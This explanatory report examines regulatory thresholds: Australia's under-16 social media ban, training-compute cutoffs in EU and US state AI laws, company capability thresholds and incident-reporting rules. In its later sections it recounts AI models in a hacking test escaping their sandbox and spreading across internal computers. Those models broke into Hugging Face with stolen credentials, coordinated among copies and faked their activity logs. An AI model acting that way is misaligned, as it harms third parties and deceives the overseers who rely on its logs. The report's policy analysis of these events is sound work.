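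What families regard as normal has also begun to change, as hoped. The share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share of parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed fell from 22.6% to 17.3%. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, which is unsurprising when so many kept their accounts.

The survey had no comparison group, and children usually join more platforms as they get older, so the law may have reduced account ownership by more than the figures suggest. Researchers could eventually compare teenagers just below and just above 16, as Carpenter and Dobkin did at 21. That will work only if platforms enforce the limit well enough that teenagers' use of them changes at 16.

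Other governments are acting before the results are in. Smalley (2026) reports in *Meta says it has removed 1.5 million under-16 accounts* that dozens of countries and the European Union have introduced restrictions for minors or are working towards them. Britain also plans to set its cutoff at 16, while the European Union's proposal concerns children under 13. Singapore is considering a graded approach that includes daily time limits for teenagers.

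Australia's regulator is investigating whether Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat have complied with the law. Reddit has challenged the law in the country's highest court, where a government lawyer defended it in November 2026 as a modest and justified limit on political expression. An independent review of the law must take place by December 2027.

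## Training compute: a measurable stand-in for what an AI model can do

Age is a convenient cutoff because a birth certificate proves it. How dangerous an AI model is is harder to establish, since a developer can test a model for weeks without discovering everything it can do. Legislators in Europe and the United States have therefore used a substitute, training compute, which a developer can estimate before training begins by multiplying a few numbers.

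### Counting the operations

A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word on average, and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. The usual estimate of the arithmetic involved is

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

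where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations, for a total of six.

Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

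6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and well under half the 10²⁶ that American states use. EU law therefore presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, while California law does not count it as a "frontier model".

The other way to estimate compute is from the hardware. Meta reported using Nvidia H100 chips for a total of about 30.8 million chip-hours. Each chip can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and Meta achieved roughly 40% of that. Multiplying these together gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about 16% more than the first estimate. This difference would matter only if Llama were close to one of the two cutoffs, and it is not.

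Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these models *N* counts only the parameters in use. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the EU line.

### The laws as they stand

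The EU AI Act applies its presumption to general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. A provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ or learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. The Commission can accept or reject the argument.

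The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the models the presumption is meant to catch. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Act lists the evidence to consider, including the model's size, the quality of its training data, its test results and how many people and businesses use it. After six months, the provider of a designated model can ask the Commission to reconsider.

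Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws with a higher cutoff. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the Illinois law as closely modelled on the other two. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserve their heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York originally defined these large developers by compute, but its legislature switched to revenue when it brought the law closer to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

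| Law | Compute line | Revenue test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | None | In force |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million for most duties | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million for the heavier duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million for the heavier duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028 |
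| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Revoked in January 2025 |

President Biden's executive order required developers to report large training runs to the federal government. Its lower threshold for biological models reflected a worry that a fairly small model trained on genetic data might help someone design a pathogen. The state laws copied the order's main threshold but left out the biological one.

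The state laws mostly require developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Illinois is the first state to also require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, including developers based elsewhere.

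The American definition of a frontier model is a much more rigid cutoff than the European one. It includes a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations even if the developer can prove the model is harmless, and it excludes one trained with 9 × 10²⁵, however capable. The revenue test narrows the laws further. Most of the duties in California's law apply only to companies that meet both the compute and revenue tests, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute. A start-up with a model far above the compute cutoff therefore has only a few duties, and a giant company whose models all stay below it has none. The European presumption ignores revenue, so it can burden a small company, but it can also cover one that builds a dangerous model before earning much money.

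### What goes into the count

After the main training run, called pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model on a smaller set of chosen examples. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a good score. The Carnegie Endowment notes that California counts the compute used in all of these stages. Illinois also adds the compute used in later material modifications to that of the original training run.

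The EU's count is broader because it includes compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission explained that the total should cover compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but not compute used only to test the finished model. The provider can calculate the total from the model's design or from the training hardware, as in the two estimates for Llama, and should aim to be within 30% of the true figure. The Commission expects this estimate before a large pretraining run starts.

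Under the guidelines, a company that further trains someone else's model also normally takes on a provider's duties, but only if its own training uses more than a third as much compute as the original model's did. If the company cannot find out the original figure and the model is one with systemic risk, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the training compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. A company could add 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations without becoming the provider of the modified model, although the same amount used to train a new model would trigger the presumption of systemic risk. The rule sensibly spares thousands of businesses that make small adjustments. But it rests on the assumption that danger changes roughly in proportion to the compute used, and a short round of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

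### The case for a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler give the fullest defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that training compute is the best available measure for deciding which general-purpose models regulators should examine.

Training compute can be counted, as the Llama example shows, while experts still disagree about how to score a model's ability to help with a cyberattack. Developers also choose the number of parameters and tokens before training starts, so they can calculate the compute in advance and prepare if a law will apply.

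Outsiders can also check a developer's reported training compute. A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, which leaves records of chip purchases, electricity use and payments to cloud companies. An inspector with access to these records could detect that a developer had reported only a tenth of the compute it used.

Finally, compute is related to capability. When developers use the same methods with more parameters and data, the model's errors in predicting text fall in a regular pattern, and better prediction has generally brought better performance on other tasks.

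Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They would use it only as a first screen, as in bowel cancer screening, to decide which models a regulator hears about and examines. Tests and risk assessments would then determine which safeguards a developer needs.

The cost formula for cutoffs gives an idea of how low the line should be. Suppose that examining a harmless model wastes $2 million, and that failing to examine a dangerous one leads to $1 billion of damage that an examination would have prevented. Examining a model is then worthwhile if its chance of being dangerous is more than about 0.2% (2 / 1,002). If figures like these are right, the line should be well below the largest models, and 10²⁵ is easier to defend than 10²⁶.

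The argument also works only if the duties that follow are light. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends the three state laws partly because their duties are light. Bailey thinks required disclosure is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The European duties are heavier, since a provider must test its model and reduce the risks it finds, but most of them still involve examining the model more closely.

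### The same ability for less compute

The researcher Sara Hooker has argued that compute thresholds are shortsighted. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her view that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Developers keep finding better training methods, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year.

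DeepSeek-V3 came out only five months after Llama 3.1 405B and used less than a tenth as much training compute, yet it beat Llama on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported. If Llama is capable enough for the EU to presume a systemic risk, DeepSeek-V3 probably was too, but its training compute was below the EU's threshold.

Better methods can quickly undermine a fixed compute threshold. If a dangerous ability takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to produce today, and better methods cut that to a third each year, a model with that ability would need 10²⁶ operations after one year and about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after two, which is below the American line. After four years it would need about 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below the European line as well. The models just under each line would therefore become more and more capable.

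Compute also doesn't measure what a model learned. An operation used to train a model on poetry counts the same as one used to train it on virology, and the Biden order's separate biological threshold was an attempt to address that. Chips can also do arithmetic with 16-bit numbers or, faster and less precisely, with 8-bit numbers, and the state laws count both kinds of operation equally.

Defenders of compute can fairly reply to much of this that a filter doesn't have to measure risk well, as long as it misses few of the models that deserve an examination. The EU has a remedy for those it misses, because the Commission could have designated a model like DeepSeek-V3 based on its test results. Ansari describes a similar position emerging among researchers, that compute is a useful first screen but not enough to regulate AI by itself.

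This reply is weaker than it seems, because a first screen's serious mistakes are the cases it misses, and better training methods cause such misses. The Commission can correct a miss, with or without an alert from the scientific panel, but only after somebody has noticed what the model can do. The definitions in the state laws don't allow any correction.

California's legislators acknowledged the problem in a finding in the law, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. In November 2026, a report for the governor recommended baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

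Some researchers would prefer a proxy closer to capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss falls when a developer finds a better method, even if compute stays the same, so it avoids Hooker's main objection. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing limits on it. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so a model could become much more dangerous while its loss stayed the same.

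### How many models are above each line

By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models it believed were above 10²⁵. The Carnegie Endowment reported in October 2025 that outside analysts put only a few models above 10²⁶, and Crowell & Moring still described the number as a handful after Illinois passed its law in July 2026.

Forecasters expected both groups to grow quickly. In a 2025 paper, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning estimated a 90% chance that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. Their range for 10²⁶ was 45 to 148. Analysts cited by Crowell & Moring expected about 30 models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

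Such forecasts estimate how many models will be above a line, but they don't show how many of those will be dangerous, or how many dangerous models will be below it. People often take them as evidence that a line is too low, since a regulator that could examine 30 models properly might struggle with 300. But while growing budgets push ordinary models over the line, better methods let capable ones stay under it. Both can happen in the same year, so a regulator could have too many harmless models to examine and still miss a dangerous one below the line.

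Kumar and Manning also considered a cutoff that moves with the largest training run to date, which they expected to cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. That would keep the workload manageable, but a model would stop being covered when somebody else built a bigger one, even though it was no safer than before.

All these counts depend on guesswork. Most leading developers stopped publishing parameter and token counts years ago, so outsiders have to infer compute from prices, speed, chip purchases and test results.

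### What Anthropic disclosed

The guesses could be far off. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier of what AI can do, as the Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some had used considerably fewer. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong.

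Anthropic had hinted at this in 2025, when it told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. The software developer Simon Willison recorded the statement.

McCandlish concluded that compute tracks progress less well than people had assumed, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. He expects this to continue as AI does more of the research into algorithms. He warned that a rule based only on 10²⁶ can miss capable models, and cited an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face that such a rule had failed to cover. Anthropic supported California's law, with its 10²⁶ line, as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish thinks that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than most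 of its rivals do, and that the lower line would therefore affect it more.

The disclosure is strong evidence against the American threshold of 10²⁶, which was meant to identify the world's most capable models but missed several from one of the best-known developers. It is weaker evidence against the European threshold of 10²⁵. A model that used a third of 10²⁶ would still be at more than three times the European threshold, though "considerably less" than 10²⁶ is too vague to establish how much compute these models used.

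It also weakens one of the arguments for compute. Vladimir Nesov, who takes part in the LessWrong thread and has published detailed compute estimates, had guessed that one generation of Anthropic's Claude Opus models used about 3 × 10²⁶. After McCandlish's statement, he thought several of them had probably used less than 10²⁶. If a careful outsider can be wrong by a factor of three or more, only an inspector with access to a company's records can verify its compute. The state laws rely heavily on developers' own reports.

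Many proposals for an international agreement on AI assume that inspectors could watch the small number of computing centres large enough to train a dangerous model. The user backslashN, who started the thread, fears that if frontier models need less compute than people thought, centres too small for anyone to watch will soon be able to train them. Nesov replies that whether this happens depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. If the strongest Claude models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, methods three times as efficient would still need 10²⁶ to match them.

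McCandlish's statement does not rule that out, since it covers most of the models but not necessarily the largest. Nesov thinks that Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, those models make Anthropic a frontier developer under California law, but the duties that apply to each frontier model do not apply to its smaller models.

The compute used to train a single model is also a poor measure of a company's resources. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip running at 40% of its maximum speed, a training run at the American line of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the run would account for about 1.4% of that quarter's spending. The rest pays for other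 models, answering customers' requests, and experiments, among other things. Through these experiments, a company discovers the methods that let its next model stay below the line.

### Why running a model is not counted

Inference means running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Ansari compared the EU's threshold with the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code, and found that none of them attaches a duty to compute spent on inference. The state laws likewise count only compute used to train or modify a model.

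This gap is growing because extra compute at this stage can make a model much more capable. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of finding a way into a computer network on each attempt. If it makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, with no change to the model or its training compute. Developers also let models reason at length before they answer, or connect them to tools and a memory so that they can work for hours. Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ in one that compensates with extra compute while it runs.

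Adding inference to the total would not solve the problem. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six in training, so a model has used as much compute in running as in training once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 47 trillion tokens. A service that handled a trillion tokens a day would reach that total in 47 days, mostly by answering harmless questions. The total would therefore measure how heavily a model is used, and a popular homework helper would cross the threshold long before a little-used model that was good at hacking.

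A measure of use would also come too late, because a developer knows its training compute before release but can only guess how much people will use the model. If it publishes the parameters for anyone to download, it may never find out. Monitoring each request would give regulators better information about dangerous use, but it would considerably reduce users' privacy.

Safety depends on how much compute somebody can devote to one harmful task, which is up to the user. A regulator could require cloud companies to identify their large customers, or require the companies that serve models to watch for suspicious patterns. Ansari examined 20 measures for monitoring and controlling models in use and judged that 15 could draw on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a government that had the model and the skill to run it as it liked. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*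 observes that the existing American laws, in California and New York, impose duties only on developers. They would need new provisions to cover the companies that run models.

The computing used to run models, which training compute doesn't count, is growing faster than the rest. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Developers can allow for this by giving a model plenty of time, tools and attempts when they test it for dangerous abilities, but they then also need a cutoff for the test results.

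## AI capability and incident thresholds

A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities needs to know which results would call for action. The largest AI companies set this out in published safety policies, which describe levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level requires. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, made these policies binding in the state by requiring large developers to publish and comply with them. But the bill lets each company define its own thresholds.

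### From an ability to a response

A capability threshold works in four steps, shown here for OpenAI's highest level for hacking, called Critical.

1. **A described ability.** OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to qualify. It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them, called zero-day exploits, without human help. Or it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.
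2. **Tests.** The company gives the model hacking exercises and measures how far it gets.
3. **A judgment.** Staff decide whether the results amount to the described ability. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group for this.
4. **A required response.** Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the next level down, High, needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them while the company is still developing it.

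The law on brain death has a similar structure, since a statute defines the condition and doctors choose the tests for it. But one of those tests, the apnea test, has a numerical cutoff for carbon dioxide, while no test score determines whether a model is Critical.

### Three companies' lines for biological weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* each set a threshold for models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

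| Company | Lower line | Higher line |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapon | The model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon |
| OpenAI | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known or new one without human involvement |
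| Google DeepMind | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |

The wording of Anthropic's higher line dates from May 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of policy changes.

The lower thresholds look alike, but the same model could be above one and below another. OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, so the help counts even if every rival chatbot now offers it. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, so staff have to estimate how many people would try to make a weapon, as well as how much the model could help them.

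All three thresholds also depend on vague words. Suppose that novices with a model's help complete 30% of the steps towards a weapon, compared with 20% without it. None of the policies states whether that is "significant" or "meaningful" help. The thresholds work much like Montana's "reasonable and proper" speed standard, even though they look like rules. But a developer's own employees, rather than a jury, decide whether its model has crossed one.

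OpenAI's thresholds for hacking have the same weakness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an online forum, called the High level "pretty vague". It also objected that a model must automate attacks to meet the definition, although it could make human hackers far more dangerous before it automated anything.

### What the tests leave out

Tests measure only part of the ability that a threshold describes. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). The increase was large, but neither score showed whether the model could attack a real company. OpenAI responded by planning as though every new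 model might reach the "High" level of cybersecurity risk.

The gap is wider in biology. Testers can ask a model exam questions or watch volunteers use it for harmless laboratory work, but they cannot have someone use it to build a weapon.

Results also depend on how hard testers try, since a few attempts can miss an ability that many would reveal. A model scores higher if testers give it better tools or switch off the filters that make it refuse. It may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

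Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told California legislators in August 2026 that the company wants its tests to be realistic because the models its customers use have internet access. Anthropic also uses simulated networks with no outside connection. These are safer, but a model's success in one is weaker evidence that it could attack a real network.

### Crossing a line and failing to rule it out

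If a model breaks into a well-defended system during a test, the testers know that it can, but failure is less informative. A model that fails 100 attempts in a row could still have a success rate of about 3%, since a model with that rate has roughly a 5% chance of failing all 100. With such a model, an attacker who made another 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

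A developer sometimes has to decide what to do when it can't show either that a model has crossed a capability threshold or that it hasn't. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time, a model could keep the company's ordinary safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold but could not rule it out, so it released the model with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards as a precaution. These include software that blocks dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model.

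The words "sufficiently far away" create a guard band of unstated width. The formula for cutoffs supports having one, because unneeded safeguards do far less harm than a biological attack. The drawback is that when a company treats a model as having crossed a line, outsiders cannot tell whether the company found a dangerous ability or only failed to rule one out.

Anthropic treated a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached its lower biology line, according to *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026). In November 2026 it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher line. Crossing the higher line is easier to rule out because a model has to match the best specialists at every stage of developing a weapon, so a clear weakness at any stage is evidence that it falls short. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*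 (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

Crossing the higher threshold might also change less than its wording suggests. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic commits to at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. That minimum already applies at the lower threshold.

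### A complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it was the first to reach High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking its own policy, and therefore California law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

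OpenAI's framework called for safeguards at this level against a model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed the model lacked this autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

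Under OpenAI's reading, the need for safeguards depends on an ability the company cannot measure well. OpenAI said it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgment, and concluded that the model "did not demonstrate" the ability. It treated that conclusion as a reason to leave out safeguards, whereas Anthropic had treated doubt about Opus 4 as a reason to add them. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model already had the world's best results on tests of completing tasks independently.

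SB 53 gives a court some way to settle such a dispute, because it requires a large developer to comply with its published policy. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance, but it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so ambiguous wording could protect a company from liability for misleading statements. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

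### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes what happened next:

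1. The sandbox had one indirect route to the internet, an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in it and exploited it.
2. They gained wider access and spread across OpenAI's internal research computers, eventually reaching one that was connected to the internet.
3. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test.
4. They broke into its systems, partly by using stolen passwords or keys.

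Nobody had told the models to leave the sandbox or attack another company. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, an investigation by the research group METR found that about 1,200 copies of the models discovered an improvised message board and 700 joined the attack. The models also faked parts of their own activity logs. The investigation covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

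In its statement of 7 August, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and gave no rating for the unreleased model. The breach closely resembles what the second part of the Critical definition describes, since the models planned and completed an attack on a real company when their only goal was to do well on a test. They also found and used a zero-day exploit, which is an element of the first part.

The definition requires a "hardened" target and either exploits against many systems or a novel strategy, so one flaw and some stolen credentials may not be enough. Outsiders could not judge this in July because they did not know how secure the sandbox was. In later tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the hardest simulated network. This supports Sol's High rating but does not establish what rating the unreleased model should have.

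### Astra and the first Critical rating

In early August OpenAI tested another upcoming model, Astra, which had played no part in the breach. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. Its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

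OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the Hugging Face breach and Astra's test results, so the threshold alone might not have stopped any training. But the company acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold, and it accepted substantial costs and delays.

By 1 September OpenAI had run more tests, and in *Path to Astra* it concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. This was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. Within days OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). A Critical rating does not prohibit release, and OpenAI judged that it had added strong enough safeguards.

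Three months later, the UK AI Security Institute provided independent evidence in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). It reported that both versions had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

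The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Both models still did original security research, and the institute believes the result supports OpenAI's rating. The result is good evidence that Astra was above the threshold, but the public already had the model by then.

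### Which incidents a developer must report

A capability threshold concerns what a model could do. Lawmakers have also set incident thresholds, which determine when a developer must tell the government about something that has happened. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

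The breach of Hugging Face apparently did not count as a reportable incident. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a transcript of a hearing on 10 August, records Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, telling legislators that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He did not say which part of the definition excluded the breach. When Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan listed possible thresholds for compute, money, deaths and damage, Snow replied only that his office was still evaluating them. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every AI company's cybersecurity incidents reportable, but also did not say why this one was excluded.

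The text of the law offers three possible explanations: too little harm, the wrong stage of use, or too little training compute.

**Harm** explains most of it. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
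- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury

The breach injured nobody, and there is no sign that it caused damage on that scale. That leaves the fourth kind, which requires no harm. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, Institute for Law and AI, July 2026) examines the three conditions for this kind.

| Condition | Arnold and Llerena's view of the breach |
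|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Possibly met, but it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide what they did |
| This happened outside a test designed to produce that behaviour | Arguably met, because OpenAI was testing for hacking ability and had not planned an attack on a real company |
| It showed a materially increased catastrophic risk | Hardest to meet, because the breach was a long way from mass injury or $1 billion in damage |

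All three conditions must hold at once. If a lawyer put their chances at 80%, 80% and 40%, and they were independent, the chance that the company had to report would be only about 26%. METR's later finding that agents faked their logs strengthens the evidence of deception, but it came out after Snow had spoken. It adds little support for the third condition, which is probably the main obstacle.

The stage at which the model was being used is a weaker explanation. The law excludes tests only in its fourth category, and only if they were designed to produce the deceptive behaviour, although KQED reported that it expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The law also requires the state's reporting form to record whether an incident involved internal use of a model, which would make little sense if only released models counted.

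The law applies only to models above its compute line, and OpenAI does not publish its training figures, so compute cannot be ruled out as a factor. It did matter for at least one other incident. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations through an internet connection left open by mistake. Guru told the hearing that one of the three involved a non-frontier model, and asked whether the compute line should be lower.

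On the public evidence, the harm requirement excludes the breach from three of the four categories, regardless of the models' compute. The catastrophic-risk condition probably excludes it from the fourth. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws have the same gap.

Arnold and Llerena object mainly that officials need information to decide whether an incident was deceptive or showed a greater risk, and reports are meant to supply that information. Under a rule that covers only mass death or enormous damage, the government would also mostly receive reports of events it had already noticed.

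The low cost of filing a report supports a much lower reporting threshold. California asks for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. If an unnecessary report wastes $5,000 of staff time and missing a warning costs the public $5 million, a developer should report any incident with more than about a 0.1% chance of being a warning. Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on whether an incident was unexpected, revealed advanced abilities, or exposed a failure of safety or security. They would reserve narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures.

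In August, OpenAI proposed a more specific line. It asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, warned that the cost could protect established developers from smaller rivals. His objection applies more strongly to constant monitoring than to a short report after a break-in.

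The public would have learned little even from a report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Most of what people know about the breach comes from Hugging Face, OpenAI and the investigators OpenAI invited in. The state attorney general has since announced his own investigation.

### Federal review without a published line

The US government reviews the most advanced models before release, but it has not published a cutoff for which models qualify. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

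On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

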